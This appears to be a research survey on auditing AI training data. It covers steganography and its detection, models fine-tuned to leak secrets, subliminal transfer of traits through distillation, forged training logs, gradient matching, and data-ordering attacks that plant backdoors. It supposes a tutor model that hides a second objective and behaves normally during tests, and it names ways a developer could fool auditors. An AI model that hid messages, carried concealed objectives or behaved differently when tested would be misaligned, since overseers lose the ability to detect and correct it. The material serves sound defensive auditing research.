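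The usual test also has a flaw that matters for auditing synthetic data. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers generally use sentences from these collections as the innocent examples, and have a language model continue the openings of those sentences to produce the message-carrying ones. A detector could therefore do well just by recognising machine-written text. That wouldn't help if a model wrote all million tutoring answers, because the auditor would need to tell the model's ordinary output from its message-carrying output. *STEGOGUARD-LM* warns that telling human from machine text doesn't show that a detector can do this.

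Large language models make better detectors than earlier software. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) reports that, after a little additional training, they were much more accurate than detectors built on BERT, an older and smaller language model. They also did best when trained on a mixture of sources to make them more general. *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024) used a similar approach because ordinary detectors struggled with text from unfamiliar sources. But Yan and colleagues list only five detection methods that suit large language models and describe the approach as underexplored.

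Detectors have done no better against provably secure schemes than the theory allows. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* reports accuracies of around 50% for trained detectors based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa, tested on output from three language models. Three people who judged a mix of 250 message-carrying and 250 ordinary texts written by GPT-2 were right 47.8% of the time. An auditor's best hope against these schemes is a flaw in the software. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites one attempt to exploit such a flaw by looking for traces left by the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

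### When the writer is itself a modified model

The auditor's baseline is less certain if the developer has tuned the model that writes the answers. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studied language models trained to leak secrets. When a prompt contained a four-letter secret, the model hid it in the wording of an otherwise ordinary reply.

The standard tests compare a model's word probabilities with those of the original model. But all tuning changes the probabilities, so a difference is not evidence of a message. Westphal and colleagues found that the changes in their leaking models were within the range that heavy ordinary tuning can produce. They also calculate that a model could hide 10 bits in each token while its probabilities moved by as little as 0.038 bits per token. That calculation is too favorable to the attacker because it assumes that the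 word the code requires is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%, which would rarely be true with 1,024 possible codes. Their measurements, which involved one bit per token, are better evidence.

Examining the models' internal activity worked better. The researchers recorded this activity as each model responded to 1,000 prompts with different secrets, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the secrets from it. Probes that used the coding scheme usually identified 95–100% of the hidden bits in the last layer of a leaking model, compared with about 60% in the original. When ordinary instructions were mixed into the leaking models' training, these probes still identified at least 96% of the bits in 15 of 16 models. Another kind of probe, which did not need the coding scheme, also showed a difference, but a smaller one.

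In a harder test, the researchers scrambled the secrets so that nobody could recover them from the replies. The bit probes then distinguished leaking models from originals in only three of eight comparisons, although the other kind still succeeded in most. Westphal and colleagues accept that future training methods may evade such probes altogether.

These probes examine a model rather than a dataset, so the tutoring auditor could use them only if the developer handed over the model that wrote the answers, and only to check for this sort of leak. From the answers alone, the auditor could not tell whether an odd distribution of words came from a hidden message or from the developer trying to make the model sound friendlier to children.

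### Counting tokens and testing predictability

Steganalysis is only one way to inspect a dataset. Baker and colleagues propose four checks that could also reveal data designed to plant a backdoor or disguise what a model is learning, for example by obfuscating biological sequences. They intend these checks to strengthen other verification methods and say that the checks cannot complete any part of the auditor's task on their own.

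One check is frequency analysis, a technique from codebreaking. The auditor counts tokens, or measures other statistical properties, and compares the results with what is normal for the declared type of data. A million tutoring answers of a hundred tokens each contain 100 million tokens, so even small deviations would show up. The count would expose long strings of random characters, and genetic sequences passed off as biology lessons. It would also expose a crude hidden lesson, such as answers that keep recommending one publisher, because the publisher's name would appear too often.

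This check misses a scheme that preserves the frequencies. It also misses a message carried by the order of the answers, because simple counts ignore order. Honest datasets may also differ from what an auditor expects, and Baker and colleagues mention regional variation, innovation and unusual uses as reasons. For example, a tutoring company that serves Scottish schools will have its own vocabulary, and an auditor who sets the limits tightly enough to catch subtle manipulation will flag its data.

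An auditor can also test how accurately a reference model they have reason to trust predicts the declared data. The accuracy shows how closely the data resembles what the model was trained on. Encrypted text and invented codes would be very hard to predict. But if a perfect scheme hides a message in the reference model's own output, that text is, on average, exactly as predictable as the model's ordinary output. The publisher's advertisements would probably pass too, since textbook recommendations are normal. Material with no hidden objective would also be hard to predict if it were in a language the reference model was barely trained on.

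Both checks need a baseline of innocent text, and synthetic data may not have a natural one. Suppose a privately tuned model drafted the tutoring answers, teachers corrected some of them, and a second model shortened the rest. Only the developer could supply comparison text produced the same way, and comparing the dataset with that text would show only whether the two are alike.

### Tracing the data to its origin

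The auditor can ask where the data came from instead of whether it looks normal. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer explain the origin of a random sample drawn from a large part of its data. For each item, the developer could give its position in a large public dataset, name the third party that supplied it or, for synthetic data, produce the program that generated it.

Tracing a random sample of pairs can expose a large fabricated section, but it will probably miss a few planted answers unless the sample is very large. If 50,000 of the million pairs had no genuine origin, tracing 100 random pairs would find at least one of them 99% of the time. If only 100 pairs were fabricated, tracing 1,000 would find one less than 10% of the time.

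Provenance also shows only that an item came from the stated source. Baker and colleagues note that the source itself may be compromised. The creator of a public dataset could have put a message in it, and so could the author of a web page copied into it. They suggest accepting only public datasets old enough that planting something in advance would be impractically slow. This would reduce performance, though perhaps not by much for a tutor, since explanations of why ice floats do not go out of date quickly. Third-party suppliers could also be accomplices, but if there are many of them, a whistleblower programme might expose the plot.

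A sender can hide a message in genuine data just by choosing which items to include. For instance, a developer could select a million tutoring answers out of ten million in an old and honest public archive, and the selection could carry the message. Tracing the answers to their source would only confirm that each was authentic. The auditor would also need to check how the developer chose them, for instance by requiring a fixed rule or a random draw that the auditor controls.

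An auditor can check the origin of synthetic data by rerunning the program that generated it. If the same model, prompts and seeds produce the same answers, the developer has told the truth about how it made them. However, the developer chose the seeds, which can themselves carry a message, and the generating model might have been built to produce harmful data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data could need a further round of auditing, covering the code and data behind it. That round might lead to another model, whose training data would also need auditing.

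### Inspection by an AI model

In the last of the four checks, a capable AI model reads the data, assesses whether it looks as expected and searches for malicious features. The model could read all one million tutoring pairs and, unlike a token count, take their meaning into account. It could notice answers that contain instructions addressed to an AI system, explanations that are subtly wrong, or praise for a particular company in a lesson on fractions.

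False alarms are easier to handle here than in steganalysis. If the inspecting model wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand, a clean dataset of a million answers would produce 1,000 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, a person could read them all in a little over eight hours. Reading a flagged answer would usually show whether the alarm was false, because the suspicious feature is in the words.

A pattern spread across many answers is harder to find. Each answer that favours a certain publisher may be reasonable, and only a comparison of thousands would show the bias. The inspecting model therefore has to look at the dataset as a whole and have some idea of which patterns matter. The model also has to be kept from the developer, who could otherwise use a copy to keep revising the data until the model flagged nothing. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect the model's weights from theft,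 so that the details of the auditor's tests stay private.

Baker and colleagues suggest storing declared programs securely so that auditors can re-examine them when methods improve. Even a developer who knew that current checks were weak might then hesitate to start a violation that would take years. Better tools would eventually expose many imperfect schemes, though not perfect ones. Subliminal learning poses a different problem for an AI inspector, because the model picks up a trait that the data never mentions.

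## Whether ordinary-looking data can teach something undeclared

Unlike a hidden message, a lesson hidden in training data does not depend on a secret key. The training procedure is public, so an auditor with the same data, code and starting weights can repeat the training and examine the resulting model.

### Why a lesson cannot be perfectly hidden

Under Hopper and colleagues' definition, steganography is secure only if no efficient test can detect the hidden message. Training a model on the text and then asking it a question is an efficient test. Suppose that a hidden pattern in the tutoring answers reliably produced a tutor that recommended one publisher's books, and that innocent answers did not. An auditor could detect the pattern by training a tutor on the declared answers and asking it to recommend a textbook, so the pattern would not meet the definition. Text that meets the definition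 can carry any message, but it can't reliably teach a model anything undeclared that the right question would reveal.

The same conclusion follows from the probabilities. If answers with the pattern had exactly the same distribution as answers without it, training on either would on average produce the same tutor. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) likewise argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that when a model passes on a liking for an animal, its output must differ somehow from an unbiased model's, or training on it would have no effect.

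In practice, auditors have to know which question to ask. They won't discover the preference if they never think to ask about textbooks, and they can't guess a secret trigger. They also need to know how a tutor trained on innocent answers would reply, because general-purpose models already have preferences.

### Training set camouflage

*Training Set Camouflage* (Sen, Alfeld and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the earliest direct statement of the problem. It describes a game with three parties. Alice has a secret classification task, such as telling photographs of women from photographs of men. Bob is a learning program that runs a standard, public algorithm. Eve inspects whatever Alice sends to Bob and blocks it if it looks suspicious. Photographs of people would reveal the secret task, and a finished model would also arouse suspicion. So Alice sends pictures from a public pool of, say, apples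 and oranges, chosen so that Bob becomes good at telling women from men.

Eve uses a two-sample test, which estimates whether two collections could have come from the same source. An innocent selection should look like a random draw from the pool, so she rejects Alice's selection if it differs too much from the pool. She sets the test to reject 5% of innocent selections. Alice knows exactly how the test works. Eve knows Bob's algorithm and has the pool, but she doesn't know the secret task.

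Sen and colleagues tried four secret tasks, two with images and two with text. Bob used logistic regression, a simple method that weights each measured feature of an item and adds up the results. Alice's selections passed Eve's test, and Bob did much better on the secret tasks after training on them than after training on a random selection. In many cases he did almost as well as when trained on the secret data itself. A human inspector would probably have approved the selections too. The fruit looked nothing like the people, and the newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey that taught Bob to separate Christian posts from atheist ones had no obvious connection with religion.

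Pictures of apples and oranges can train a model to separate women from men because a trained logistic regression model is only a list of weights, and those weights can score any picture. Many different lists separate apples from oranges about equally well, and some of them also happen to separate women from men. The only private information Bob needs is whether "orange" now stands for "woman" or "man".

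Alice's items are all genuine and correctly labelled, so tracing their origin would reveal nothing, as with a message hidden by selection. Sen and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a hiring model on only part of its records because using all of them would take too long. Whoever chooses the records could choose ones that teach the model a racial or gender bias.

The experiments were small, with selections of 2 to 500 items from pools of roughly 1,200 to 2,000. Sen and colleagues expect larger datasets to favour Eve, because her test becomes more powerful as the samples grow, so a large pool or a requirement to send many items would make her harder to fool. More classes should also help her, because Alice would have more trouble finding a cover task whose classes can stand in for the secret ones. Alice and Bob would also have to agree in advance on a longer list of which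 class stands for which. But Eve's test is weaker when each item has many features, as text and images do.

It would seem difficult for Alice to teach a model something undeclared through a million tutoring answers, although a language model also has far more weights for her to influence than Bob's model did. We can't tell from results for logistic regression which of these matters more.

### The subliminal learning experiments

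Language models can learn something from training data even when nobody chose the individual examples to teach it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats. They then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before training.

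The shift can be large. Hadley and Gultepe trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 30,000 number sequences for each animal, and it then chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Nief and colleagues got a Qwen model to name wolves 50% of the time, up from 9%.

Several controls rule out simple explanations:

- **Training on numbers in general.** Students that trained on sequences from a teacher without the instruction did not acquire the preference.
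- **Visible clues.** Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the data, and also showed the sequences to a model as part of its prompt instead of training on them. As Hadley and Gultepe report, neither approach revealed the animal, even with thousands of examples in the prompt.
- **Simple number frequencies.** Shuffling the numbers within the replies destroyed the effect, although it left the count of each number unchanged.
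- **The instruction itself.** The effect also occurred when the teacher had acquired its preference through training.

The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and worked solutions to maths problems, and they transmitted misaligned behaviour as well as preferences for particular animals. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tested seven more kinds of data, including lists of minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. They removed references to the animal using word-based rules and a language model that judged each reply. Every kind of data still transmitted some preferences, but the strength varied widely. News summaries passed on a preference for whales nearly 100% of the time but never passed on one for giraffes.

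News summaries are ordinary prose, much like tutoring answers. Developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. If the tutoring company had a general-purpose model write the million answers and then tuned the same model on them, it would recreate the conditions of these experiments, and a preference could pass into the tutor without anyone intending it.

### What the theorem proves

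Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that has the same starting weights as its teacher. The simplest version takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved away from the shared starting weights by a small displacement d. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, then

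student's step ≈ η × Jᵀ J d

where η is again the learning rate. Multiplying this step by the teacher's displacement shows how far the two point the same way:

d · (student's step) ≈ η × |J d|²

Because a squared length is never negative, the student either moves partly towards the teacher or, if the two don't differ on the inputs, doesn't move. The calculation doesn't depend on what the inputs are about. If the teacher took one step towards liking cats, a student that imitates its number sequences also takes a small step towards liking cats.

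The theorem covers only a single small step from the shared starting weights, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far away. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the best-known experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instruction, so the theorem does not directly apply.

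A toy experiment tests what happens over many training steps. A small network learns to classify handwritten digits with ten outputs, and has three spare outputs that mean nothing. A second network, the student, begins with the same starting weights as the first and trains only to match its spare outputs on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) notes that the student is never trained on the original images or their labels. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students still identified 55% of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

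Kitkana and Arora compared each training step with the step that would have most improved digit reading. The two were almost at right angles, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the small shared part, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. So a bias too small to matter in any one step can have a large effect over a whole training run, and a student's progress on its declared task may give no sign that it is learning something else.

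### Competing explanations

The theorem shows why some transfer is possible but not how a list of numbers affects a language model's favourite animal. Zur and colleagues propose that certain words and numbers are entangled inside the model, so making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued when they trained only on numbers without such links. They traced the effect to a small share of positions in the data, where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. When they left these positions out of training, the transfer disappeared.

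Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed push that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They also found that training gives the student a similar vector. Cancelling the teacher's vector while it wrote its numbers removed nearly all of the transfer, and cancelling the student's removed over half of the acquired preference.

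This account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how well the push alone could change the original model's answers and how strongly students acquired the preference. The push had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer any of them.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about teachers that receive a written instruction. In Hadley and Gultepe's two models, students of such teachers did not seem to learn a single steering vector, and the researchers could not recover a working one from the numbers. They argue that the link between the animal and the numbers is mostly an accident of random structure in the weights. To test this, they added random noise to both the teacher's and the student's weights. The noise should have weakened the transfer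 if the link depended on meaning, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in the other. Hadley and Gultepe say this does not prove that noise is the cause in unaltered models. Blank and colleagues accept that steering vectors don't explain the whole effect.

If Hadley and Gultepe are right, even an inspector who understood the numbers perfectly would find nothing about cats in them. They also found no trace of the animal in the original model's internal activity as it processed the data. They did find some trace in the gradients, but only for teachers they had steered directly, and only because they knew which animals to compare with.

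### How easily the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a fragile by-product of training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on that developers often train instead of changing all of a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that training all the weights did not transmit preferences in any of three models. But the toy digit network shows that adapters aren't always necessary, and OpenAI does not publish the tuning method behind the service that Cloud and colleagues used for their GPT models.

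The effect also depends on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. The Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time when it had the same standing instructions as during training, and 13% of the time when it had none. If an auditor tested the tutor with different instructions from the ones used with pupils, they could miss a preference that pupils would encounter.

Different teams sometimes get opposite results from the same model. Hadley and Gultepe found extremely strong transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, where Nief and colleagues found none. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, saw very little change in the same model with ordinary tuning, but then produced the effect by changing the student's training method. They argue that the data contains the trait both times and that some students fail to learn it. A single training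 test that finds no transfer is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean, unless the auditor trains exactly as the developer will.

### Related preferences

Most experiments only check whether the student acquired the teacher's exact preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong gave each teacher one of 30 favourite answers, which were colours, cities or animals, and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. In 56% of cases, an answer from the same group did, such as a similar colour or a related animal.

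Related preferences rose together in all 30 combinations of model, data type and training method that Zhao and Zhong tested. The changes were broad early in training and became more specific later. Zhao and Zhong measured gains relative to the original model, so the answer that gained most was not always the student model's most probable one. But the general result also held for the final probabilities.

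These findings help auditors in one way, because a test can detect a change without targeting the exact preference. If a teacher favoured one textbook publisher, questions about similar publishers might also show a shift. But this spread to related preferences makes it harder to work out what the teacher originally preferred, and someone who wanted to plant a precise preference might get a similar one instead. All of the students in the study shared a base model with their teachers.

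### Transfer between different base models

In the original experiments, the effect largely depended on that shared base. Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, transfer was close to zero. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because different models represent the same concept in different ways, so a preference also has different accidental effects on their number sequences. They took steering vectors for ten traits from each of two models, OLMo and Qwen. A model's own vector for a trait helped it predict number sequences it had written under that trait, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's sequences.

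*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a hidden preference could pass between model families despite all 11 data-level defences tested. An auditor therefore cannot rule out a hidden lesson just by requiring that synthetic data come from an unrelated model.

Selecting from genuine examples can have a similar effect, as it did in training set camouflage, without anyone having to write a false or suspicious answer. Aden-Ali and colleagues developed a way to select from real preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Hu and colleagues repeated the work with selections that seemed unrelated to the intended trait. Five models, four of them unrelated to the one that guided the selection, became more sycophantic or more misaligned than they did after training on a random selection.

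### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

An auditor who suspects the tutor of favouring a publisher can ask it about publishers. A preference that nobody has thought of is harder to detect. Egan and colleagues say that all earlier defences required knowing the trait, but Hu and colleagues had already published a method in September 2026 that does not require this.

Their method, SALVE, searches for a written instruction that would explain the dataset. For each candidate instruction s, it measures how well the original model predicts the data when it has that instruction. In theory, the average loss splits into two parts:

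loss(s) = H + D(true‖s)

H is the entropy of the data under the teacher's true instruction and is the same for every candidate. D is the relative entropy between the answers the true instruction produces and those the candidate would produce, so a smaller D means a closer guess. D is zero when the candidate is the true instruction and, under mild conditions, positive for every other candidate. A perfect search over unlimited data would therefore recover the teacher's instruction exactly.

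The search method SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, before any student had trained on them. Its closest predecessor succeeded in 7 of 20, and seven other search methods in none. SALVE often succeeded even with data from which students had learned nothing. When Hu and colleagues diluted the sequences with clean ones, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the concentration where students began to change. It was much less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a written instruction.

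A tutoring dataset would be harder to check. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets they built to have a hidden effect, and they warn that one instruction may describe only a dataset's most obvious features. For the tutoring answers, the best instruction might describe a patient science teacher and leave out a faint preference for one publisher. The recovered instructions can also contain invented details. One correctly described sycophancy but also included a claim that the model was very judgmental about carbohydrates.

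Egan and colleagues take a different approach with STIFLE. They collect several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher and train a separate copy of the original model on each. The skills that the copies learn should vary from task to task, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change all the copies in much the same way. STIFLE looks for the change in weights that is most consistent across the copies. In effect, it divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change. An example with invented numbers shows why this helps:

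| Direction in the weights | Average change | Standard deviation | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Useful skill | 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The skill makes up most of the average, but after the division the trait is about 75 times larger. Egan and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error. They measure a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by the square of its average, which is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill in this example. The share of STIFLE's answer that points away from the trait is at most about (0.01 / 0.25)², or 0.16%. The proof assumes that the trait is more consistent than any shared skill, that its strength does not rise and fall with the skills, and that the tasks are varied enough for their individual effects to cancel.

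Egan and colleagues worked out the direction for each animal from nine tasks and applied it to a model trained on a tenth. Subtracting a suitable amount removed the preference, and the model still performed its task as well as before. To identify the trait, they made a large change along the same direction. The model then mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so an auditor would not have to guess which preference to test for. Even larger changes made its output incoherent.

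STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues recommend it only for screening. They tested it on one seven-billion-parameter model, using small adapters and animal preferences as the traits. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. An auditor who had only the tutoring answers would need more data generated by that teacher, and a dishonest developer could substitute a clean model for the teacher.

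A trait that appears inconsistently may escape detection. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since a student model would not reliably inherit such a trait. The argument is weaker for a trait that appears only in certain circumstances, such as a backdoor, because it could matter a great deal even if it rarely appeared. They leave that case to future work.

### Preferences, objectives and abilities

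The experiments show that data can shift a model's preferences, its attitude to a person or country, and its tendency to flatter users or give harmful answers. An unapproved preference already means the approval process has failed, but it is much less than a complete second objective. If the tutor had a second objective, it might steer pupils towards one company's paid courses, choose moments when no teacher would notice and behave normally during tests. None of the experiments tested for anything this elaborate. According to Nature Asia, the researchers behind the original study acknowledge that traits such as favourite animals are simplistic and that it is unclear how models could learn more complex traits subliminally.

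There is even less evidence that language models can acquire new abilities this way. The toy network did gain a real ability when it learned to read digits from noise, but it was tiny and had its teacher's exact numerical outputs to copy. In language models, the results of Blank and colleagues suggest that a preference transfers only if the original model already represents it strongly enough to be brought out, which would mean the data adjusts something the model already has.

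A general-purpose model can already persuade people and plan ahead, so a hidden objective would only have to redirect those abilities. A strong enough preference might do that, but no one has yet shown that a model will make plans to satisfy a preference it learned from unrelated data.

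## Whether one dataset can imitate the gradients of another

Training data affects a model's weights only through its gradients. Approved data that produced the same gradients as unapproved data would therefore teach the model the same things, whatever the approved data appeared to be about. Subliminal learning is a loose and usually unintended version of this. A developer with a specific hidden objective would need closer control over the gradients.

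Approved data acts as a gradient signal for unapproved data if, at the weights w that the model has when it trains on the data,

|g(w, approved batch) − g(w, unapproved batch)| ≤ ε

The bars stand for the overall size of the difference across all the weights. If ε is zero, a step on tutoring answers about ice changes the model exactly as a step on the unapproved material would. If every step matched exactly, the tutor would become the model that the unapproved material would have produced. If ε is small but not zero, the two models may gradually diverge.

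### A match at one value of the weights

The simplest model has a single weight, w, and predicts that y equals w times x. With the loss ½(wx − y)², the gradient for one example is

g = (wx − y)x

The example (x = 1, y = 2) eventually brings w to 2, while (x = 2, y = 1) brings it to 0.5. They teach different things, but at w = 0 their gradients are identical:

| Weight w | Gradient from (1, 2) | Gradient from (2, 1) |
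|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes w from 0 to 0.2 with either example. The gradients differ at the second step, and by w = 1 they point in opposite directions. A developer who knows that training will start at 0 can swap one example for the other, but only for one step. Imitating the next step would take another example, fitted to w = 0.2, so the developer would need to know the weights in advance.

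### Forged training records

Research on this subject began with the deletion of personal data. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, so a company may need to show that its model no longer depends on someone's data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers whether a training log could prove this. The log lists each checkpoint and the batch used to reach the next one. An auditor repeats a step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint.

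A dishonest company could keep the checkpoints unchanged and, in its training log, replace any batch containing the deleted data with another batch that has nearly the same gradient. The log would still pass after this substitution, which is called data forging. Thudi and colleagues concluded that checkpoints alone cannot show which data a model learned from, so an auditor has to verify how the company trained the model.

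Their proof relies on averaging. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so large batches from the same source tend to have similar gradients. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², the probability that a batch of b examples is at least ε away from the long-run average is at most

σ² / (bε²)

For σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, this limit is 25% for batches of 100 and 0.25% for batches of 10,000. Two batches that are both within 0.2 of the average are within 0.4 of each other. With large enough batches, the match can be as close as the company likes.

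However, the theorem covers only datasets drawn from the same source. It shows that one large batch of tutoring answers can stand in for another. That could conceal the use of a particular pupil's essay, but it doesn't establish that tutoring answers can stand in for weapons data. Different kinds of data generally have different average gradients, and larger batches make that difference clearer.

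Thudi and colleagues also forged steps for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, replacing batches that contained one chosen image. With batches of 1,000, the forged weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. The difference was still below 10⁻⁴ when all the replacements came from a set of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training data.

### Forging errors and hardware noise

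Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ would give a forger away depends on how exactly an auditor can repeat honest training. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise in four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and compared it with the errors from published forging methods:

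| Number format | Largest error in honest re-runs | Error when forging a whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| float32 (standard precision) | About 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, depending on the model | At least 10,000 times the noise |
| float16 (faster, less precise) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 10,000 times the noise |
| bfloat16 (faster, least precise) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times the noise |

An auditor who knew the normal level of noise would easily catch these forgeries. Replacing a single example in a large batch is harder to detect. The error was between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the noise, though in bfloat16 it was sometimes no larger than the noise. The best forgeries replaced examples that the model had already learned well. Such examples have small gradients, so they were barely changing the model.

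The auditor also has to decide how much error to allow. For the digit-reading network, Suliman and colleagues measured noise of about 10⁻⁸ when they repeated the training on the same type of chip, but between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ on a different type. A forgery with an error of 10⁻⁶ would therefore stand out if the auditor used the same type of chip, but might pass on a different type. An auditor who raises the limit to avoid rejecting honest developers makes forging easier.

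*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced exactly the same step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. But Suliman and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only existing forging methods, which take replacements from the original dataset, and that it requires the auditor to reject any error. They consider that requirement unrealistic when the auditor lacks the original hardware, although they measured zero error with the same hardware and settings that fix the order of the arithmetic.

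These results concern developers who lie about which data they used. If the developer really trained on the imitating data, the imitation only has to be close enough for the model to learn the hidden objective, which may be much easier than fooling a check for forgery.

### How rare matching data is

Suliman and colleagues proved that a single example cannot be forged exactly in a fully connected network, where every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Adding a constant c to the one-weight model shows why. The model then predicts wx + c, and its error on an example is r = wx + c − y. The gradient for c is r, and the gradient for w is r times x. A second example with the same two gradients must have the same r. Unless r is zero, it must also have the same x, and therefore the same y.

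A batch gives a forger more freedom than a single example because only the average gradient has to match. Suliman and colleagues proved that infinitely many different batches can have the same gradient if the batch is large enough compared with the network's first layer. Most of these batches are useless for forging images because their values aren't valid pixels, which must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. The researchers know of no efficient way to find a matching batch of valid images, and conjecture that it may be infeasible even for simple models. Trying every possibility is impractical because there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images the size of one handwritten digit.

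Near matches are also rare. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives an upper bound on the share of all possible examples whose gradient is within ε of a given one. For a linear model with d input features, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^d when ε is small, so with ten features, halving ε cuts the bound about a thousandfold. The paper also proves a similar but weaker bound for more general models.

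Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger has to engineer the data, and that engineered data will be atypical enough for statistical tests to detect. The first conclusion is better supported. Matching data is so rare that a developer won't come across it by luck, but it may still look normal. Any particular honest answer about ice is also extremely unlikely to turn up by chance, and it still reads normally.

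### Imitating gradients with text

The closest work on language models, *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025), has a different purpose. It describes a way to generate readable text whose gradient resembles that of real examples at the known weights of an existing model. Finding the best readable match is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. But an approximate match at the starting weights can still be useful, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) is usually short and changes the weights relatively little. The paper proves that training on the synthetic text ends close to where training on the real data would have ended.

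The tutoring assistant is also a fine-tuned model, so this result is more relevant to it than the digit experiments are. However, the synthetic text replaces real data for the same task. A hidden objective would require text about one subject to have the same training effect as text about another, which the method does not aim to achieve.

*Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) gives an idea of what can happen when training data doesn't have to be readable. Its training inputs are lists of numbers optimised to change a language model in useful ways. The closest text to one input was a jumble of word fragments and mixed scripts. Any inspector would reject such material, and converting the numbers to text also loses some of the information that made them useful for training.

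### What the order of the data can do

A developer can also influence a model without changing the data, by choosing the order of the training examples. In the one-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at w = 0, training on (1, 2) and then (2, 1) gives w = 0.32, while the reverse order gives 0.38. Over many small steps, most of the change in the weights is the same in any order, but a smaller part depends on the order because each step alters the gradients of later steps.

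Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that rearranging training data can seriously damage a model. An image classifier normally reached 91% accuracy on new images. Its accuracy fell to between 26% and 31% when they changed which images shared a batch, and to about 79% when they changed only the order of the batches. The effects were less consistent for a small model that sorts news stories by topic. Reordering the batches hardly changed its accuracy, but some ways of rearranging the stories between batches lowered it to below 60%.

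They also used genuine data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They selected ordinary images whose combined gradient approximated that of images containing the trigger. The backdoor worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model's weights during training, and 68% if the attacker relied on a substitute model. With altered images, the backdoor worked 99% of the time.

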